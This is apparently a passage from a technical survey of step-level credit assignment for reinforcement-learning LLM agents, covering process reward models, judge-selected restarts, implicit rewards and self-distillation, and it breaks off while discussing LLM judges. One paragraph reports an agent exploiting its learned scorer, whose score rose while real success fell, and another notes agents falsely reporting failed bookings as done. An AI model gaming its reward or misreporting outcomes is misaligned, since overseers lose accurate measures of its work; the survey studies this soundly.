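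*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that a Monte Carlo label reflects the success of later completions, not whether the step itself was valid. Even with perfect estimates, a wrong turn gets a high score if the agent nearly always recovers from it. Scoring steps this way suits agents better than mathematical proofs. Xi and colleagues argue that an agent's actions have no clear-cut correctness, since an agent that clicks the wrong button can often go back. But if an agent deletes a file that the final test doesn't check, the deletion doesn't lower the step's score.

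When several attempts pass through the same state, the trainer can compare what followed without any restarts. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a growing number of methods that do this, starting with GiGPO, which adds such comparisons to GRPO. These methods save the computation that restarts would need, but they give no step-level signal for a state that only one attempt reaches.

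### AgentPRM: learning from the next estimate

Two methods published in 2025 are called AgentPRM. Xi and colleagues' version, from November, avoids restarts by using temporal-difference learning, in which the scorer's estimate at one step helps set the target for the step before it.

Let $M_t$ be the scorer's current estimate of the chance of success after step $t$. Without discounting, and with a reward only at the end, the target for that step works out as

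$$\hat Q_t=M_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots,\qquad \delta_t=M_t-M_{t-1}$$

At the last step, the real outcome replaces the estimate. Suppose the scorer currently gives 0.30 to reading the cookbook, 0.30 to the inventory check, 0.50 to taking the knife and 0.70 to chopping the tomato. With $\lambda=0.95$, the value Xi and colleagues used, the target for reading the cookbook is 0.90 if the meal succeeds and 0.08 if the last move ruins it. These targets are close to the outcome, so the method is nearer to Monte Carlo than its name suggests. The method uses 16 ordinary attempts at each task, and the scorer averages over them as it learns.

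*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that most language-model training still relies on Monte Carlo returns, and that it is an open question whether learning more from intermediate estimates would work better.

The loss function has two parts, which Xi and colleagues call "promise" and "progress":

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(M_t-\hat Q_t\big)^2\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big)^2\Big]$$

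The first part of the loss penalises errors in the scores, and the second penalises errors in the change from one step to the next. Suppose the targets before and after an inventory check are both 0.40. A scorer that gives 0.50 for both is off by 0.10 each time, but correctly shows no progress. A scorer that gives 0.30 and then 0.50 is also off by 0.10 each time, but makes the check look useful. Only the second part of the loss distinguishes the two scorers. With $\beta=1$, as in the experiments, it adds 0.04 to the second scorer's loss and nothing to the first's.

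The progress term assumes that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The value of a state then equals the value of the action that led to it, so the scorer can calculate an action's advantage by subtracting the previous step's score from its own. If results are random, this method can credit an action for luck. Suppose a search tool works half the time, and the agent has an 80% chance of success if it works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Calling the tool then has a value of 0.50. If the search works and the agent's next action changes nothing, that action scores 0.80 and gets an advantage of 0.30, which is due entirely to the search having worked. The assumption is reasonable for a simulated shop, but much less so for a live website.

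### AgentPRM works well for search

Xi and colleagues mainly used the scorer to guide a beam search. In the widest search, the program keeps eight partial attempts. The agent proposes eight next actions for each, and the program continues with the eight that the scorer rates highest. The agent's parameters stay the same throughout. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| What guides the search | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
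|---|---|---|---|
| No search, agent after SFT | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Outcome model, which learns to predict the final result | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Value-only model, which gives each step the attempt's reward | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The lead is large in WebShop and TextCraft and negligible in BabyAI. With the smaller 0.5B model, widening the WebShop search lowered the success rate from 19.5% to 8.0% when the outcome model guided it, but raised it from 30.5% to 62.5% with AgentPRM. A wider search is more likely to include an action that the scorer overrates, so a weak scorer can do more harm as the search grows.

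Monte Carlo labelling used 1.9 times as many tokens as the temporal-difference method in WebShop, 2.8 times as many in BabyAI and 1.5 times as many in mathematics. The temporal-difference method should save more on longer tasks. Restarting 16 times after each step takes about twice as many steps as 16 fresh attempts when an attempt has five steps, and nearly ten times as many when it has twenty.

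The Monte Carlo version reached 70.5 in WebShop, so temporal differences account for only 5.5 points of AgentPRM's 21.5-point lead over the value-only model. Even that may overstate their benefit, because the Monte Carlo labels used the all-or-nothing rule instead of the share of successes. Removing the progress term also lowered performance, probably because the term makes the scorer more accurate about small differences between neighbouring steps. The drop can't come from advantages ranking actions differently from values, because all the candidate actions at one point share the same $V$ and subtracting it leaves their order unchanged.

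Much less evidence comes from training an agent with the scores. Xi and colleagues ran PPO with Qwen2.5-3B in BabyAI and TextCraft, but not in WebShop, where the search results were most impressive. Training was steadier and better with AgentPRM than with the other learned reward models. However, the only reward for each attempt was AgentPRM's estimate at the final step, so the experiment tested its scoring of whole attempts and doesn't show that rewarding each step helps an agent learn.

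### Choudhury's AgentPRM: training the scorer and the agent in turn

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, published the other AgentPRM in February of that year, and it does use step scores to train the agent. It repeats three stages:

1. The current agent makes 10,000 attempts. The trainer looks up every attempt that passed through the same history and action, and the average reward of those attempts becomes the label.
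2. The scorer learns to predict these labels.
3. The agent proposes different actions for the same recorded history. The scorer ranks them, and online DPO makes the better one more probable.

The first stage needs no restarts, but if only one attempt passed through a history, that history's label is just the attempt's result. In the third stage, a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the previous round's version, because the scorer was trained on that version's attempts and becomes unreliable when the agent behaves very differently.

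After SFT, Llama 3.2 3B succeeded on 64.9% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. Three rounds of further training raised this to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%. It reached 91.0% when the agent sampled 16 candidate actions at every step and took the one with the highest score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model at the time, scored 76.1% without training on the tasks. The SAPO paper later reported that PPO with outcome rewards alone did as well or better, though with a newer base model.

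Choudhury also found the agent exploiting the scorer. In one run, the agent's score from the PRM kept rising while its real success rate fell from 82% to 70%. Training several scorers on different parts of the data didn't expose the problem, because all of their scores rose together. Retraining the scorer on the agent's new attempts helps, which is a good reason to alternate between training the scorer and training the agent. But only the real success rate reliably revealed the problem, so the method still needs final outcomes from the environment.

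The first round improved slowly because the agent rarely tried anything new. Two separate changes improved on its best result of 73.9% without changing the scorer. Adding a few lines to the prompt that asked the agent to hypothesize where the object might be raised the result to 84%. Starting half of the training examples from situations an expert had reached raised it to 82%, but this requires an expert.

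Choudhury also trained a scorer on ranked pairs of actions instead of absolute chances, and it did about as well. This seems at odds with the benefit Xi and colleagues found from modelling progress, but the ranked scorer had much less data because it could only use histories from which the agent had tried more than one action.

### InversePRM: demonstrations in place of outcomes

Choudhury's InversePRM is for tasks where nobody can supply an outcome reward but an expert can demonstrate. It starts from the fact that the immediate reward for an action equals the action's value minus the discounted value of what comes next. The scorer learns to make this difference,

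$$d=Q(h,a)-\gamma\,Q(h',a'),$$

high for the expert's steps and low for the agent's. Here $h'$ is the history after the action, and $a'$ is what the current agent would do next. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{expert}}[\log\sigma(d)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{agent}}[\log(1-\sigma(d))]$$

The plus sign before the second term in the paper is presumably a misprint, because it would push the agent's own steps towards high scores too.

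Like StepAgent's discriminator, InversePRM learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. But InversePRM produces a long-run value, so an action can score well because of what it leads to later.

InversePRM learned from 10,000 demonstrations by an expert model that succeeded on 91.0% of tasks. It reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, while SFT on the same demonstrations reached 63.4%. Choudhury attributes the difference to the InversePRM agent acting in the environment and learning to correct its own mistakes. The version that learned from outcomes reached 73.9% after one round and 85.8% after two. The demonstrations therefore mainly reduced the number of attempts needed and improved the final result only slightly.

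### Letting a judge choose which steps to test

Restarting from every step wastes most of its effort on moves that don't matter. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ask a language model to find the decisive moment, then use restarts to check it. Their method, PROVER, adds three stages to GRPO:

1. The judge compares a successful attempt with failed attempts at the same task. It can search the failures and read parts of them before it picks up to four consecutive steps that may explain the difference.
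2. The trainer restores the environment to just before and just after those steps, and the current agent finishes the task eight times from each point.
3. If more continuations succeed from the later point, the difference in success rates is added to the GRPO advantage of those steps.

Suppose one of four cooking attempts succeeds, giving it an advantage of 0.75 before any scaling. The judge picks the move "take knife" from that attempt. Three of eight continuations started just before the move succeed, compared with five of eight started just after it. This difference of 0.25 raises the move's advantage to 1.00, while every other move in the attempt keeps 0.75. Because the judge doesn't set the size of the reward, it can waste restarts but can't directly give credit to a useless step.

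Noise can still make a step that did nothing look useful. If the agent's chance of success is 40% both before and after an inventory check, more of the eight continuations from after the check will succeed than of the eight from before it about 40% of the time. PROVER ignores negative differences, so when the judge picks a step like this, they can't cancel out the false positive ones.

Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, where an agent answers questions by searching a collection of texts:

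| Method | Source of extra credit | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 |
| GRPO with more attempts | none | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
| GiGPO | attempts that reach the same state | 97.0 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| SPO-chain | restarts at fixed points | 94.3 | 47.5 | 39.9 |
| CriticSearch | a judge's verdict on each action | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 |
| PROVER, random steps | restarts around random steps | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
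| PROVER | restarts around steps the judge picks | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

PROVER beat ordinary GRPO in every test, and the comparison with a version of GRPO that made more attempts shows that extra sampling doesn't explain the gain. In WebShop, however, CriticSearch and SPO-chain did about as well as PROVER. Jung and colleagues averaged three evaluations for the main results, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

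The judge's choice of steps mattered. In SearchQA, restarts showed a positive effect for 62.5% of the steps the judge chose and 19.5% of those chosen at random. The judge was GPT-5.4-mini, but a strong model wasn't necessary. With the locally run Qwen3.5-9B as judge, the trained agent scored 98.5 in ALFWorld and 45.8 in SearchQA, compared with 96.3 and 43.8 with the larger GPT-5.4. Spotting a decisive step afterward, with successes and failures to compare, may well be easier than performing the task.

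In ALFWorld, PROVER generated only 2.4% more tokens than GRPO, and the judge cost about four cents per update. SPO-chain, which tests many points in every successful attempt, generated 78% more. Token counts don't include the time spent restoring environments, though. Each SearchQA update took 2.25 minutes with PROVER, 62% longer than the 1.39 minutes with GRPO. PROVER also needs an environment that can be restored, and at least one success in each group it examines.

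### How reliable are step scorers for tool use?

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 984 choices between a correct tool call and a plausible wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. In a typical case, an agent has to copy files with a command that only works inside the current folder. The correct call changes folder first, and the wrong one tries to copy the files straight away.

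| Model | Average over four sets of tasks | BFCL tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.4 | 44.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 75.1 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.4 | 30.1 |
| Four PRMs for maths or web browsing | 49.2–52.8 | 36.9–53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO as a tool-use scorer | 78.6 | 86.4 |

The PRMs for maths and web browsing were barely better than guessing on average, so scorers don't seem to transfer easily to new kinds of task. Similarly, *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* cites an earlier mathematics benchmark on which trained PRMs did worse than ordinary prompted models once the problems differed from the PRMs' training data.

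The specialised scorer's narrow overall lead comes entirely from BFCL, one of the two sources of its training examples. GPT-5 beat it on each of the other three sets. Oddly, GPT-5 did worse than chance on BFCL, perhaps because strong models miss the same constraints that the agents miss, or because some labels are wrong. For these tasks, a language model found the first error in each failed attempt and wrote the correction. Three other models then voted on the labels. People agreed with the models' decisions in 96 of 100 sampled cases, though the sample covered the whole benchmark, not just BFCL.

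Li and colleagues also used the models to choose among eight candidates during a search. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to improve the agent more, while those that scored below 50% often made it perform worse than it did without search.

Prompted models have particular trouble judging neutral steps. On Fan and colleagues' human-labelled attempts, the best of 20 models labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of attempts. The models tended to rate steps too favourably and often mistook neutral steps for helpful ones, which is the same error as rewarding the inventory check. Restarts could correct this error by showing that a neutral step hadn't changed the chance of success.

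### Do process reward models need expert labels?

Xi and colleagues calculated their step labels from the outcomes of the agent's own attempts, and no person or stronger model rated a step. Yao and colleagues cite this work in the PRM row of their checklist and say that the method is not label-free, which is wrong for the step labels.

The agent did begin with 300 demonstrations, which probably mattered to the scorer too, because if every attempt fails, every label is zero and the scorer has nothing to learn. Choudhury's agent also began with SFT. But PPO needs some initial ability too. Since the checklist counts PPO as label-free, it should also count Xi and colleagues' PRM as label-free.

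Some other PRMs do depend on experts. *TRCA* (2026) contrasts PRMs trained on many human ratings of individual steps with those that get their labels from restarts or tree search. InversePRM needs demonstrations, and the ToolPRMBench scorer learned from pairs that its developers built using reference solutions.

The checklist also lists the PRM as providing a dense reward. A PRM can provide one, but in Xi and colleagues' own PPO runs the agent received a single score per attempt. Choudhury's experiments support the claim better, because there the PRM ranked the agent's actions at individual steps.

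The cross for calibration is harder to dispute. Both AgentPRMs train the scorer to predict the chance of success, using loss functions that reward accurate probabilities. Xi and colleagues show that steps in successful attempts get higher scores than steps in failed ones. That is enough for ranking actions, but it doesn't establish that steps scored 0.8 lead to success 80% of the time.

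## Can step rewards be read from a model's own probabilities?

A language model assigns a probability to every action it might take, so a trainer may be able to get step scores without restarting the environment or asking anyone to rate a step. The trainer compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same action, or that one model assigns to it with and without extra information. An action scores well if its probability is higher under the better-trained model or with the extra information.

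### How two probabilities make a score

The score is usually the logarithm of a ratio:

$$r(h,a)=\beta\log\frac{p_1(a\mid h)}{p_0(a\mid h)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the baseline, $p_1$ comes from the model with more training or more information, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The DPO derivation and on-policy distillation both use scores of this form. With $\beta=1$, the cooking attempt might look like this:

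| Move | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| examine cookbook | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| check inventory | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| take knife | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.92 |
| chop tomato | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.47 |
| prepare meal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Preparing the meal scores zero even though it finishes the task, because both models would nearly always do it at that point. The scores add up to 0.92, the logarithm of 2.5, because $p_1$ is 2.5 times as likely as $p_0$ to choose this whole sequence of moves.

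How useful these scores are depends on why the two models differ. A high score may mean that the move helps if $p_1$ has learned from successful attempts, but if $p_1$ differs only in style, the score rewards moves written in that style.

### iStar: learning step scores from whole attempts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, a paper accepted at ICLR 2026, train the second model alongside the agent. They call it an implicit PRM, because it is an ordinary language model whose step scores come from its probabilities. Their method, iStar, repeats this loop:

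1. The agent makes a group of attempts at each task, and a program or a judge scores the outcomes.
2. The trainer pairs successful attempts with unsuccessful ones.
3. DPO trains the implicit PRM on these pairs, with the agent's previous version as the reference policy.
4. Each step's reward is the log-ratio between the implicit PRM and that previous version.
5. The agent learns from the outcomes and the step rewards together.

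An attempt's log-ratio is the sum of its steps' log-ratios, so the DPO loss fits step rewards whose totals predict which attempt won. The loss constrains only the totals, so we can't tell from one pair whether the knife or the cookbook made the difference. But over many pairs, moves that recur in the better attempts should gain probability.

The trainer then standardises the step rewards across the group and adds them to the outcome advantage:

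$$A(a_t)=A^{\mathrm{outcome}}(\tau)+\alpha A^{\mathrm{step}}(a_t)$$

Suppose the cooking attempt was the only success among four, so GRPO gives every move in it +1.73. If the standardised step rewards are −1.6 for the inventory check and +1.4 for the knife, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the totals are +0.93 and +2.43. The useless check still gets credit for the success, but much less than the knife.

Liu and colleagues tested iStar in WebShop and in VisualSokoban, a puzzle where the agent sees a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The agents were 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. For these tests, they combined iStar with RLOO, which is closely related to GRPO and compares each attempt with the average of the others.

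| Method | Extra credit for steps | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | none | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GRPO | none | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| PRIME | implicit rewards for single tokens | 81.5% | not tested |
| GiGPO | attempts that reach the same state | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | implicit rewards for steps | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The lead over GiGPO in WebShop is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it could be chance. The VisualSokoban result is more convincing, and it makes sense that step credit would help in a game where one bad push can be impossible to undo.

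The third environment was SOTOPIA, in which two agents with private goals hold a conversation and GPT-4o rates how well each achieved its goal. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised a Llama 3.1 8B agent's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these as gains of 14% and 48%, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or increases of about 2% and 7%.

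One of the paper's ablations compares scoring steps with scoring tokens. A step can contain a long stretch of reasoning before a short command, and many of its tokens could have been different without changing what the agent did, so crediting each token separately adds noise to the update. Averaging reduces this noise. If 100 tokens have independent errors of about 0.5 each, the error in their average is about 0.05. In WebShop, training with step scores reached 89.1%, compared with 82.0% for token scores and 76.6% for outcomes alone. But these are single runs, and iStar averaged 86.5% over three runs, so the ablation probably exaggerates the difference.

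iStar doesn't need anyone to label individual steps, but it still needs a way to tell which attempts were better. WebShop has its own scoring program for this. SOTOPIA relies on a model's judgement, so the model's mistakes will affect the step rewards too.

### Progress advantage: scores left over from earlier training

Developers often have a suitable pair of models already, namely a model that has gone through reinforcement learning and the version from before that training. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, call the log-ratio between the two "progress advantage". They prove that, under certain conditions, it equals the advantage of an action:

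$$Q^*(h,a)-V^*(h)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)}$$

The proof applies the reasoning behind DPO to each decision, with the action's value $Q^*$ in place of the response's reward. $Q^*$ averages over the environment's possible replies, so the result holds even if those replies are random. Earlier work treated the same ratio as the step's reward, which is correct only in a deterministic environment.

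These values include the KL penalty, so this ratio isn't quite the advantage calculated from success rates. Its average over the policy's own actions is a KL divergence, which is never negative, rather than zero as for an ordinary advantage. A long attempt can therefore have a high total just because it is long. Averaging over tokens or steps, as Oh and colleagues often do, avoids this.

The theorem assumes that training found the best possible policy for its penalised reward, which outsiders can't check. It also requires the reference policy that the developers used, but companies seldom release intermediate checkpoints, so Oh and colleagues used public base models instead. To cover algorithms that have clipping but no KL penalty, they assume that every probability stays within a small factor of its value under the reference policy. Clipping encourages this within one update, but over hundreds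 of updates the policy can move much further from the reference.

Progress advantage needs no new labels because it relies on those already used to train the model. Its largest assumption is that the reward the developers trained on suits the new task, since the ratio recovers the advantage for that reward. If the reward favoured correct maths and pleasant conversation, the ratio reflects those goals, which may have little to do with an airline's refund policy.

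In the main test, an agent made eight attempts at each task and progress advantage chose one of them. These are the success rates for Qwen3.5-9B on multi-turn tool calls (BFCL), shopping, general tool use (AgentDojo) and airline customer service (τ²-bench):

| How the attempt was chosen | BFCL | WebShop | AgentDojo | τ²-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight | 38.5 | 26.4 | 89.0 | 64.8 |
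| ThinkPRM-14B, a trained PRM | 40.0 | 33.0 | 88.7 | 58.0 |
| Progress advantage | 42.5 | 42.0 | 91.8 | 72.0 |
| One attempt with no randomness | 42.5 | 21.0 | 94.8 | 60.0 |
| Perfect choice among the eight | 48.0 | 49.0 | 94.8 | 78.0 |

Progress advantage captured most of the available gain in WebShop. But on BFCL and AgentDojo, the agent did at least as well without it, by making a single attempt and always choosing its most probable token. The pattern was the same for Gemma4-4B.

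Oh and colleagues also used progress advantage to predict which attempts had succeeded. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models, progress advantage reached 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the attempts by reading them, did worse in most of the airline comparisons but reached 0.85 to 0.90 on retail for three of the four models. The airline test had only 50 tasks per model.

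To test how much the wrong reference matters, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two small games and kept a copy from before training as the true reference. In Sokoban, choosing among 128 attempts by the ratio with the true reference found a successful one for all 64 starting positions. With the public base model as the reference, the same method beat a random choice by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where moves sometimes slip at random, the choice of reference made little difference, and neither reference came close to a perfect choice.

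All these experiments evaluate finished attempts. They don't show that an agent would learn from progress advantage as a reward, and training the same model on it might mostly repeat the earlier training.

### Self-distillation: the model teaches itself in hindsight

A single model can also supply both probabilities if one of them takes into account what happened next. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method of this kind called SDPO:

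1. The model attempts a task.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message. If another attempt at the task succeeded, that attempt can serve as the feedback.
3. The same model rereads its own attempt with the feedback in its prompt and computes a new probability for each token.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities toward the new ones.

The advantage of a token $y_t$ is $\log\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the task and $f$ the feedback. This is distillation from a teacher, but the teacher is the same model after seeing the feedback, not a more capable one. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that listed the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback, the model lowered the probability of only a few tokens, where the mistake was.

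SDPO reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. But training and testing used the same problems, with half the test cases held back during training. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with separate problems for testing. Over 200 updates, GRPO improved three models by 2.6 to 4.9 points on the new problems, while SDPO made all three worse by 0.5 to 9.9 points.

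SDPO also generalised poorly across subjects. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one of five science and tool-use subjects at a time and tested it on the other four. For four of the five training subjects, SDPO lowered the average score on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

These tasks involve a single response, and the results for agents are more extreme. In *What and When to Distill*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the environment's immediate reply to each action. SDPO alone succeeded on 33.3% of ALFWorld tasks and none of the WebShop tasks, while GRPO succeeded on 75.3% and 64.1%.

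Their own method, SERL, reached 90.0% and 80.1% by giving hindsight a smaller role. The outcome determines whether an action gains or loses probability, and hindsight mainly adjusts the size of the change. Suppose an attempt fails, so that each of its moves has an advantage of −0.58. After reading the game's reply, the model raises its probability for taking the knife from 0.20 to 0.25. At full strength, SERL multiplies that move's advantage by $0.20/0.25=0.8$, which shrinks the penalty to −0.46. SERL limits the multiplier to a fixed range, applies it only to the command, not the reasoning before it, and phases it out as training continues. It also keeps a small direct distillation loss on the commands.

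Taking the knife still gets a penalty in this example, though it was a good move. *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of letting the outcome set the direction of the update. Doing so prevents a mistaken teacher from reversing the update, but it also prevents a correct teacher from rewarding a good step in a failed attempt.

Giving the teacher more hindsight didn't always help. Li and colleagues got slightly higher scores, 90.4% and 81.3%, when the teacher's input included a successful attempt as well as the immediate reply. Adding the rest of the current attempt lowered ALFWorld success to 76.1%. A teacher whose input shows where the tomato turned up will favour walking straight there, but the agent won't have that information when it chooses. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, calls this problem leakage.

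### Training on the environment's replies alone

SERL needs the task's reward, and SDPO often needs to know which attempts succeeded. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) present SELF, a method that uses only the text the environment returns, with no rewards, success labels or stronger teacher. It combines self-distillation with a second task, in which the agent predicts the environment's reply to each of its actions.

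They tested it on τ-bench retail, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, and on AppWorld. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Signal | τ-bench retail | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 35.7% | 22.6% |
| SDPO | replies | 36.8% | 25.0% |
| SDPO | replies, true answers and success labels | 30.6% | 19.1% |
| GRPO | task reward | 39.1% | 32.1% |
| SELF | replies | 43.2% | 35.7% |

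SELF's two parts, the prediction task and self-distillation, depended on each other. On τ-bench, a smaller Qwen3 model scored 27.2% before training, 38.7% after training with both parts, 29.4% with self-distillation alone and 20.1% with the prediction task alone. Learning how the shop's software responds probably helps the model interpret a reply in hindsight.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to learning an agent task without ground truth about success, but it doesn't make rewards unnecessary. The GRPO agent here was weak, and Pu and colleagues' larger agent did far better on AppWorld by learning from outcomes alone. The software's replies also don't reveal every mistake. An error message shows that a call failed, but if the agent refunds the wrong order, the software may just confirm the refund.

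### Does probability reward what is familiar instead of what works?

Models give high probability to common phrases and conventional moves, so a reward made from probabilities could teach an agent to be predictable. This objection is strongest when the reward is one model's probability with nothing to compare it to. In the cooking table, $p_1$ alone would rank preparing the meal (0.90) far above taking the knife (0.50).

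In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) use a reward of this kind, the log-probability that a separate, frozen model gives to the agent's text. They trained small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to follow instructions, and judges preferred the trained models to the starting models in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. They acknowledge that the reward measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is correct.

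A control experiment shows that the frozen scorer's knowledge matters. For one small Qwen model, a randomly initialised scorer produced a win rate of 55.8%, while the best real scorer produced 70.0%. Some of the gain therefore came from training on almost any signal. The reward uses no ground truth, but the main scorer was a larger, instruction-trained model, and maximising the reward trains the agent to behave more like that model, which is close to distillation from a stronger teacher. The experiments also didn't include agents, whose unusual actions may be the ones that solve the task.

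Taking a ratio should help, because familiarity raises both probabilities and so partly cancels out. In an example from Oh and colleagues, an airline agent correctly refuses a cancellation. The trained model's probability alone gave the agent's correct tool calls low scores, perhaps because such strings are rarer than ordinary prose, while the ratio gave them positive scores. Over the whole airline prediction test, though, the two methods barely differed, with an average rank of 2.25 for the ratio and 2.31 for the plain probability.

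In self-distillation, it is possible to say exactly what the ratio measures. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, apply Bayes' rule to feedback $z$:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h,z)}{\pi(a\mid h)}=\log\frac{P(z\mid h,a)}{P(z\mid h)}$$

The left side is the score, and the right side is how much the action raises the model's probability of the feedback. The scores for an attempt sum to the pointwise mutual information between the attempt and the feedback. Suppose $z$ is the news that the meal succeeded, and the model's implied chance of success starts at 40%. The ratios in the cooking table then take it to 50%, 25%, 62.5%, 100% and 100%. These scores reflect only the model's beliefs, though they resemble those of a process reward model. For example, checking the inventory didn't really halve the chance of success.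 The identity also assumes that the model's probabilities with and without feedback are consistent with each other, which training doesn't guarantee.

Shen and colleagues found the familiarity problem here too. In an answer to a programming problem, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" scored about as highly as the choice of algorithm. Their correction, CREDIT, subtracts part of the probability that the teacher gives the same text when it is paired with an unrelated problem, so text that would suit any problem scores lower. CREDIT had the best overall results on coding, science and tool-use tasks, although its gains over SDPO were small where SDPO already worked well.

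Other evidence suggests that the teacher's signal can have little to do with correctness. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a larger model's solution to each maths problem. On text problems, the student gained 1.95 points whether the solutions were right or wrong. On problems with images, it gained 3.7 points with right solutions and 3.0 with wrong ones. The larger model had also solved each of these problems at least once, so its wrong solutions were probably close to correct. Still, the student seems to have learned mainly from how the larger model reasoned.

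Changing what the teacher sees can make the signal more specific. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a critique matched to each step of the student's work beat a reference solution by 5.27 points. A reference solution takes a different route and uses different words, so it lowers the probability of correct steps as well as mistakes. But the critique came from a separate model, so this version still depends on ordinary written AI feedback.

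The clearest evidence against the objection comes from a reward tied to a known answer. In *InfoMem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent that reads a long document in pieces, keeps notes and answers a question from them. They reward the notes for their information gain, which is how much seeing the notes raises the model's average log-probability for the correct answer's tokens. As a test, they gave the scorer one true passage and two copies with the crucial facts changed. All three were about equally familiar in style, but the true one nearly always scored highest. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.977, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give 0.61. Ranking the passages by text similarity gave at most 0.73.

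A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 12.8% on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, compared with 10.0% when trained with outcome-only GRPO. But Han and colleagues apply the information gain only to attempts that got the answer right, so the method needs a correct answer for every training question. It also gives the finished notes a single score, so it doesn't show which reading step added the useful fact.

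## Can a language-model judge replace the environment's reward?

Most of the methods so far need either a known answer or a program that can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Many tasks have neither. No simple program can decide whether a research report is sound, and a phone app may not let outside software check whether a setting has changed. A language model can instead read what the agent did and judge the attempt, and the trainer turns the verdict into a reward.

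### How a verdict becomes a reward

The judge's prompt contains the task, evidence of what happened and instructions for grading. For a chatbot, the evidence can be just the answer. Under one prompt in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the judge must consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, then give a score from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that software can read.

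Judging an agent takes more evidence, because an agent can report that it booked a flight when the booking failed. *PORTool* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its judge the whole trajectory, including the tools' responses and error messages. The judge outputs "true", "false" or "unable to answer", which the trainer converts into rewards of +1, −1 and 0. The "unable to answer" label separates sensible attempts cut short by a broken tool from wrong answers.

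Verdicts can take several forms. Suppose the cooking agent follows the recipe and prepares the meal, but checks its inventory for no reason along the way:

| Form of verdict | What the judge might answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | pass | 1 |
| Score | 8 out of 10 | 0.8 |
| Rubric | prepares the meal (weight 5): yes; follows the recipe (weight 3): yes; wastes no moves (weight 2): no | 0.8 |
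| Comparison | better than five of the seven other attempts | 0.71 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula for a rubric:

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

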